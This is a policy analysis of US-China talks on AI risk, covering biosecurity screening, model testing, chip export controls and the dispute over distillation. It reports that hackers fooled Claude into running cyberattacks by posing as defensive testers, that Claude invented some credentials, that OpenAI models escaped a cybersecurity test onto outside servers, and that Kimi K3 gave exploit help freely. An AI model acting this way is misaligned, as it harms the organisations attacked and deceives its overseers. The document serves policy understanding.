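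Bessent gave another reason for China's interest, telling CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, Lawder reported. Both explanations could be true, since a country that is behind has more to fear from a model it can't use. But most of the evidence that Mythos alarmed Chinese officials comes from Americans and outside analysts. The summit would have taken place without Mythos, though the model is probably why AI moved up the agenda and why non-state actors became the main American concern.

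### What cooperation would involve

Neither government has published a plan for the protocol. The table sets out the main measures it could include.

| Measure | United States | China | What sharing could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | A 2024 framework for federally funded buyers, which Trump ordered officials to replace in May 2025 | A general biosecurity law; big suppliers such as BGI and GenScript screen voluntarily | Customers' research, and the sequences each government fears most |
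| Protecting model weights from theft | Mostly the developers' own security | General laws on network and data security, and the developers' own security | Ways to break in |
| Testing before release | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Compulsory security assessment and registration of public services, with a strong focus on content | What each side's models can do, and hazardous test questions |
| Safeguards on open-weight models | Mostly the developers' choice | Mostly the developers' choice, though official safety guidance warns of misuse | Training data and methods |
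| Police cooperation | Legal assistance agreement with China since 2001, but no extradition treaty | The same agreement | Informants, surveillance methods and possibly state hackers |

DNA screening can make it harder to obtain the material for a virus, a step that AI can't perform by itself. A terrorist with a model's instructions for making a virus would still need this material, and might order it as synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone could evade screening by ordering half of a sequence in each country, so that neither supplier saw the whole. Suppliers could detect this by comparing orders across the border, but they would have to disclose confidential research.

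They could share improvements to their screening software much more easily. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing software often failed to recognise them. The team then worked with suppliers on a patch that caught most of the redesigned sequences. A Chinese supplier could install such a patch without telling anyone about its customers.

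The United States and China have much less room to cooperate on protecting weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. But each government considers the other's intelligence services among the most likely thieves, and a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help those services. The two sides could still warn each other if a criminal group offered stolen weights for sale.

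Officials could explain how they grade models' answers in tests, or how long they let testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press suggests exchanging methods for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful help from a model, for biological and chemical weapons. Joint tests are more difficult. Some Chinese experts fear that they would let American intelligence collect information on China's leading companies, particularly if the testers wanted to see weights or training data. This fear has some basis, since former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

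American and Chinese police already cooperate on drug cases. According to Xinhua's list of results from the September summit, the two countries' agencies jointly solved several cases and arrested dozens of suspects. An AI case would require other evidence, such as a developer's record of what a suspect asked its model to do. American officials might worry that China would request such records to pursue dissidents. The cooperation could also stop suddenly, as law enforcement talks did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

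Before the New York talks, Washington suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Companies could exchange warnings faster than governments, but the companies are competitors, and US officials wanted to use the same talks to accuse Chinese developers of distillation.

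### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. They included some that DeepSeek had not used in its own report, and the model did worse on several of these.

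One benchmark had 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of them, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Critics objected to CAISI's use of private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. Keeping the benchmarks private also prevents developers from training their models on the answers.

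The gap in hacking ability looked smaller by the summer. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. However, it was harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

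In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's ability to develop exploits and to attack a simulated company network. In the exploit test, leading American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. In the network test, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

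K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If that were its true success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and defenders of a real network might notice the failures. Still, Mythos had succeeded in only three of ten attempts when the British institute gave it the same simulation in April. K3's success came three months later, and anyone would soon be able to download K3.

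CAISI isn't a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the K3 results as evidence of American dominance. But British participation makes those results more credible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance. That finding is the most relevant to misuse, and it has little to do with who is ahead.

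### Who would pay for limits on open models

Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a limit on releasing such models would mainly restrict Chinese companies. American developers keep their best models on their own servers, where they can quickly ban a user or strengthen a safeguard. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards block prompts designed to bypass them.

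Open release also has commercial value for Chinese companies. It attracts foreign users who would not send their data to a server in China, and those users supply their own computing power, which Chinese developers lack. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release K3's weights only four days after the joint assessment. Moonshot went ahead with the release, TechInformed reported, under a licence that requires some large commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement, though criminals can ignore the licence.

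Beijing has its own reasons to want limits, because criminals can use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. That danger will grow as Chinese models improve. In the spring, Amodei said that China's best systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, which would put a Chinese equivalent between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. If Chinese companies gave defenders access to such a model before publishing its weights, the delay would protect both countries, but the companies would lose some of the advantage of openness during that time.

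They would give up much less by guarding against biological misuse. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the British institute removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after extensive retraining and lost little general ability, though they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. The same method would work poorly against hacking, because a model finds flaws in software by understanding code, which is much of what customers want from it.

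### When the attackers work for a state

Each government also accuses the other's hackers of misusing AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-documented case of AI-assisted state hacking. The company said that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It broke into a few of the targets but also made up some of the passwords it reported finding.

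China denied involvement, and security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported more modest use. They said two groups linked to the Chinese state, along with Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups, had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code.

China makes similar accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. Chinese state media reported that the attackers had used AI. China released little evidence that outsiders could check, so this case is weaker than Anthropic's. Still, it shows that Beijing also sees the other government as a source of the danger.

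A pledge that covered only non-state actors would be easier to sign because it would not restrict either country's spies. But it would be difficult to apply, since some hackers work both for a state and for themselves. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking both on the orders of Chinese security agencies and on their own initiative, then selling what they stole. To help Washington arrest such people, Beijing would have to expose its own contractors.

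### Where cooperation could still work

In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for the AI talks by value and feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues or worked on AI safety. Non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from chemical, biological and nuclear materials all came near the top of the combined ratings. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and he mentions no Chinese officials among them.

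The software proposal is attractive because banks and hospitals in both countries run much of the same open-source code, and a patch protects all of them. But a government that learns of a flaw before a patch exists could use it to attack. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese hackers benefit from these reports. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. The two sides could safely coordinate the release of finished patches, but they are unlikely to trust each other with a list of unpatched flaws.

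Biological misuse is the best subject for cooperation. Neither government gains from a terrorist's pandemic, and each can screen DNA orders and filter training data at home without showing the other its models. The two countries' police could also work together against criminals with no ties to either state. Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists is much less realistic for hacking. K3's weights are already public, and Beijing would have to restrain its own companies to keep them from releasing the weights of stronger models.

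## What each government wants from the talks

Both governments want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but the rest of their aims differ widely. American officials have mainly asked for practical arrangements to address specific dangers. Chinese officials accept some of these arrangements, but they also want to change how the world makes rules for AI and how the United States treats China. The table draws on official texts and remarks by leaders and officials since 2023.

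| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Uncontrollable AI agents; cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | Misuse, loss of control, deepfakes and military miscalculation |
| Testing | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Tests graded by risk, under rules each country chooses for itself |
| Incidents | A direct line for warnings | The same line, and wider sharing of information about threats |
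| Global rules | None that would restrict AI | Rules made through the UN |
| Poorer countries | Sell them American AI | Give them computing power, training and more say over the rules |
| Technology restrictions | Keep and enforce them | End them |
| Standing | Stay ahead of China | Equality with the United States |
| Human control | Human judgment "in command" | AI "always under human control" |

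Bessent listed the dangers in September as possible subjects for later sessions, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The two lists are compatible, at least in general terms, on dangers, testing, incidents and human control. On global rules, technology restrictions and standing, one government can get what it wants only if the other loses out. The September agreement left out those three subjects.

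### Beijing's programme

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls and a month before he met Biden at Woodside. The initiative, a short statement of principles, says that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop AI, and that none should use technological monopolies or exclusive groups to hold others back. Xi also proposed discussing a new international body for AI within the UN, with a stronger voice for developing countries.

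The initiative also asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi repeated this three-year-old wording to Trump in September and November 2026. The repetition suggests a settled policy, but it isn't evidence that he had moved towards the American position. The initiative's request was addressed to developers, which is another reason not to treat the phrase as a promise about military operations.

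China turned the principles into a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, including infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats and building emergency response systems. China therefore endorsed something like an incident channel more than a year before Bessent proposed one.

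Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in the city. China launched the organisation there in 2026. Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of bypassing the UN by working with small groups of allies, yet the new organisation is also outside the UN system. They would answer that it is open to all countries and supports the UN's work. The organisation also gives China a leading role that it would have to share at the UN.

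### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay begins with familiar dangers, such as forged recordings of politicians and AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems. Qing Yuan then writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

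According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which makes the passage slightly less dramatic for some Chinese readers.

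The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls, saying these seriously erode trust and make it hard to cooperate on military AI and risk assessment.

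The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan calls for risk monitoring, emergency response and safety red lines, but recommends that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, namely climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday public services. Following this advice would mean putting off talks about runaway AI until the two countries had learned to cooperate on these subjects.

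Still, the sentence was probably deliberate. On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay, including the warning but leaving out the passage on export controls. The site had also carried a commentary by Zhong Yan in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong called loss of control a real risk, but also used the incident to argue that Washington leaves too much to the market and neglects safety.

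### Washington's programme

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan three days before China published its own. The American plan lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. It aims for American dominance in AI and calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies and partners. The administration also promised to enforce export controls more strictly. It did not propose talks with China about risk.

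But some of the plan's domestic measures resemble what Bessent later sought from Beijing. The administration told CAISI to test frontier models for cyber and biological weapons risks and wanted federal agencies to prepare for AI incidents. It also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI, the agency best qualified to exchange testing methods with China, is therefore also responsible for exposing faults in Chinese models.

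Discussing international rules for AI at the APEC leaders' session in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports for the quote. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the wording as "globalist regulation". IANS also reported that Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

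Opposing "robust" regulation would also rule out strong domestic laws or a strict agreement with China, while opposing "globalist" regulation mainly means rejecting the UN. "Globalist" seems more likely to be the correct wording. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes the remark as being about global rules, and jacquesthibs quotes Trump as saying the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". But in both versions Trump also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which leaves little room for strict guardrails of any kind.

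At the same session, Xi promoted wider use of AI and easier data flows across borders, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. The sum is small for an industry that spends billions on a single data centre, but the offer supports China's claim to speak for countries that want access to AI.

### Comparing the policy documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, government standards and company papers. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them line by line in the original languages, and labelled 430 passages by the risk or method of governance under discussion. Two of the researchers independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

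The researchers found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. Among methods of governance, overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and the public. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing, the subjects closest to Bessent's list. Within dangerous capabilities, the two countries agreed fairly well about chemical and biological weapons. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of them in the United States.

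The two countries agreed most on subjects they have little need to discuss at a summit. The study describes the situation in early 2024. It relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and left out international declarations such as Xi's 2023 initiative. A new comparison would probably find more overlap on loss of control, because Chinese official writing has changed, and less on regulation, because American policy has changed too.

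Scientists from the two countries have jointly used stronger language about extreme AI risk than their governments have. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial (Track II) meetings, which said that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed in Britain in November 2023, acknowledges that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm but does not call the danger existential.

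### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English-language debates about AI, safety usually means preventing accidents and loss of control, while security means protecting against enemies or thieves. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI's *anquan* risks, which appeared as "safety risks" in Xinhua's official English text and "security risks" in the EconoTimes summary. Both translations are fair, but they suggest different risks to English readers.

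The *Qiushi* essay uses the word *anquan* in discussing both attacks on power grids and threats to human survival. It also condemns countries that put their own *anquan* above that of others, a complaint about American policy. A promise to cooperate on "AI *anquan*" could therefore give a Chinese negotiator a reason to bring up export controls.

*Anquan* also covers control of what people read. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a test by a Chinese state think tank that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. If American officials proposed a session on safety testing and brought specialists in biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts might send the regulators who stop chatbots from producing banned material, because each delegation had understood the agenda differently.

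English usage is also changing. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Trump administration avoids the word "safety", and Vice President JD Vance has mocked "hand-wringing about safety". In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, a change that is easy to lose in Chinese translation. Negotiators can avoid most of the confusion by naming the event they fear, such as a model copying itself to another company's server without permission. Bessent already does this fairly well in his list of dangers.

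### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

Arms control specialists traditionally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. Trump and Xi have applied the phrase to their whole relationship. According to *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), people in Washington often use it to mean reducing risk between rivals. Wang Yi's version, in which Taiwan is central, also requires the United States to respect China's "core interests" and path of development, and to keep competition within "proper limits".

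The Chinese foreign ministry has described the AI talks as part of this relationship, so how the relationship is defined affects whether the talks continue during a crisis. If Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan a week before an AI session, American officials would see even more reason to meet, but Chinese officials could say the United States had broken the conditions for the session and suspend it, as they did the arms control consultations in 2024.

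If the action plan that Xi and Trump promised in Shenzhen includes the AI Dialogue but does not protect it from other disputes, China will find it easier to justify cancelling a session.

### Beijing's motives

Chinese leaders may be worried about AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an official safety framework that warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Chinese developers openly pursue AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. This is weak evidence that the worry isn't real, because American companies pursue the same goal while warning about it.

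Liu puts more weight on status. In this reading, Beijing values the talks because they show the United States treating China as an equal. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) fits this reading well. It treats Bessent's phrase "two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China was a peer, despite his remark about how far behind China was.

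In September 2026, China accepted the AI Dialogue and the incident channel without any announced concession on chips. This suggests that relief from export controls is no longer a condition for talking, though Beijing may still demand it before making larger commitments. Others think relief is China's main goal. That was a reasonable conclusion after Geneva, and the Fudan paper still calls chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity".

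Chinese officials probably accepted this particular channel because they were concerned about AI. It is harder to tell how much the desire for status mattered, because China gains status from any meeting with the United States, whether or not the meeting makes anyone safer.

### Washington's motives

American officials say they want to stop shared dangers, and their interest grew soon after Mythos appeared, which supports that explanation. But Bessent also said in an interview, Reuters reported, that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan paper attributes to the United States an ambition to set global norms. That ambition is consistent with Trump's speech in Shenzhen if he rejects only rules made by others, and American practices could spread through exports without a UN vote.

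Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The evidence for this is weak, because the model that changed minds in Washington was American and its makers were ahead of their Chinese rivals. Bessent similarly claims that China wants to talk because it is behind.

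Washington wants to preserve the American lead, which limits what it will offer. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for this reason, according to ChinaTechNews. According to Liu, Trump also wanted visible results before the midterm elections. He could announce an incident channel at a summit without restricting any American company.

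## Chip export controls in the negotiations

The September agreement did not cover chips, the subject that Chinese officials raise most often. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from American companies, especially Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit how many of these chips Chinese developers can get.

Chip export controls matter to talks about AI risk partly because they change the risk. A developer with fewer chips builds new models more slowly and can run fewer copies of them at once. The controls also give the United States something it could trade in negotiations. They make the Chinese government suspicious, because the United States is asking China to be careful with AI while trying to slow China's progress in it.

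Some Americans combine these two aims openly. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe the United States can risk slowing its own developers only if it slows China's at the same time. That may be right, but a Chinese official who hears it will find it hard to tell a safety proposal from an attempt to hold China back.

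### The rules from 2022 to 2026

American rules grade a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip when the controls began, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

| Date | Decision | Threshold or product |
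|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more, combined with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second (A100, H100) |
| October 2023 | Wider controls | TPP of 4,800 at any link speed, or 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into each square millimetre (adds A800, H800) |
| April 2025 | Ban in practice on the H20 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 (TPP 2,368) |
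| July–August 2025 | Reversal | H20 licences, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | Sales of the H200 (TPP about 15,800) to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | A licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total |

Nvidia soon got around the first rule by designing the A800 and H800 for China. These chips had slower links to other chips, which kept them legal, but retained most of their computing power. The 2023 rule blocked both, so Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, making it better suited to running trained models than training new ones.

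The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. A rule published in January 2026 added conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained blocked.

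None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Export law mainly covers shipments of goods, and a company in Beijing that uses a data centre in Malaysia over the internet imports nothing. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on November 16, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP. About 760 H200s would reach that limit, which is a tiny cluster by frontier standards. Data centres that work together count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them.

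Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company alleged to have diverted Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) noted that the department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia. The rule took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi.

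### What China could buy in December 2026

According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence. The companies also needed permission from their own government. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August, Beijing was approving imports case by case, and that most of each buyer's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

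A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, about 2% of its revenue. It had stopped shipping them by November 17, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

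Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build a domestic supply, and said China was probably many years behind. He did not mention Beijing's import licences, which must also have kept orders down.

Rented and smuggled chips matter more. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its rules on both and also ended H200 sales, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 it would have five to 17 times as much, depending mostly on how many chips China could make itself. If Trump instead let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies under supervision, the American lead would fall to between three and five times. These are a single firm's projections, but they suggest that the November rule could affect China far more than the H200 decision did.

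### Rare earths and the truce

China's best response to the chip controls is to restrict mineral exports. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

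China used rare earths as leverage in April 2025, after Trump's tariff increases, by requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of the metals. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop work because they lacked magnets. The United States responded with new limits on chip-design software. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted the software limits soon after. The H20 reversal followed in July, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said openly that the H20 had been part of the deal on magnets.

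Both sides then imposed broader controls. In late September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On October 9, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. China would review sales for advanced chips and for AI with military potential case by case, much as American rules do for chips. Both governments suspended these measures for a year in the Busan truce.

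China has extended its pause on the October rare earth controls to January 10, 2027, the day the truce expires, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the April licensing requirements for seven metals never lapsed, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out, so China can slow deliveries at any time without announcing a new policy.

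These exchanges show that the United States can use chip controls to gain concessions from China. It gained a steadier supply of minerals, but the published terms of the truce included nothing on AI safety.

### The distillation dispute

A developer can also narrow the gap without more chips through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, but the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

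In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale through large numbers of disguised accounts. By July, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions.

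China's commerce ministry rejected the charge as unfounded and called it "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). A spokesperson argued that Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading American ones. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to those models.

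The argument about timing is weak, because a company can copy a rival model's answers throughout training and release its own model soon after the rival does. The charge of a double standard is stronger, but developers of Chinese open-weight models usually permit others to build on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competitors. Still, breaking a company's terms of service is not obviously theft, and American courts have not settled who, if anyone, owns a model's answers.

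Washington did impose sanctions over trade secrets in October, but ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) shows that those concerned a former Google employee accused of stealing intellectual property. The distillation dispute hinders safety cooperation more directly, because American officials want China's help in keeping powerful models away from criminals while accusing Chinese companies of using fake accounts to copy those models.

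### How issue linkage works

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. It can help negotiators reach a deal that they could not reach on either subject alone, or prevent one they could otherwise have reached.

Suppose the two governments are discussing joint tests of AI models, an incident channel and looser chip controls. The invented numbers below represent what each government thinks it would gain or lose compared with no deal.

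| Proposal | United States | China | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | +5 | −1 | No |
| Looser chip controls | −3 | +4 | No |
| Joint tests and looser controls | +2 | +3 | Yes |
| Incident channel | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Incident channel and looser controls | −1 | +6 | No |

China would refuse a deal on joint tests alone because the tests expose its companies to American inspection, and the United States would not loosen its export controls without getting something in return. Combining the two proposals leaves both governments better off, because each gains more on the issue it cares about than it loses on the other.

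Both governments already want the incident channel, so it needs no such help. If China insists on looser controls in return, the United States would be worse off by 1 overall and would refuse, and both would lose a channel worth 2 to each. China could make the package acceptable by adding something the United States values at more than 1, such as a long-term supply of rare earths, but a dispute over rare earths could then end the channel too.

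Once the channel exists, Beijing could also use linkage as a threat, by saying it will close the channel if Washington tightens the controls. If tightening is worth 3 to the United States, Washington will do it anyway, the channel will close, and each side will lose 2. The threat works only if the channel is worth more to Washington than tighter controls. Even then, Washington might not believe it, because closing the channel would also hurt China.

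Nobody knows these values, and officials in the same government disagree about them. Nvidia has long argued that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Anyone who accepts this would count looser controls as a gain for the United States and would sell the chips without asking for anything in return.

### Leverage, pretext or separate subjects

Some officials and analysts think the controls make talks possible. They say China negotiates because it is behind and wants something, and that lifting the controls early would leave Washington with nothing to offer. Bessent shares part of this view, crediting the American lead for China's interest in guardrails. The 2025 bargain over magnets supports the argument, at least for trade. The argument also depends on Washington being willing to give up some controls in exchange for the right concessions.

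The opposite view is that the controls make serious talks impossible because they convince Beijing that safety is a pretext. In June, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). An official who believes this will treat a request to inspect a Chinese laboratory, or to delay a model's release, as another restriction. American policy has made the suspicion more reasonable by allowing H200 sales to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, which does not reduce any danger the chips pose.

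The remaining position is that the two governments can discuss AI risk separately from chip controls, because each would want to hear about a runaway AI agent no matter how many chips the other had. Bessent expressed this view in November, when he said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander shared it and wanted export controls kept off the agenda.

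### Geneva in 2024

China's protest against the controls in Geneva fits the view that they make serious talks impossible, but the controls also gave China a reason to attend. Chhabra refused to bargain over them, so the talks did not show what China would have conceded in exchange for easing them.

His refusal had some logic, because a government that receives chips keeps them even if it later breaks its safety promises, and in 2024 neither side had a good way to check such promises. The example above assumes that both halves of a package are equally reliable. If Washington had thought there was a 50% chance that China would honour the joint tests, the tests' expected value would have fallen from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 Washington would have lost on chips.

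### The September summit

China accepted the AI Dialogue and the incident channel without any announced relief on chips. This is strong evidence that export controls do not make agreement impossible, and it suggests that the two governments can keep AI risk and chip controls separate.

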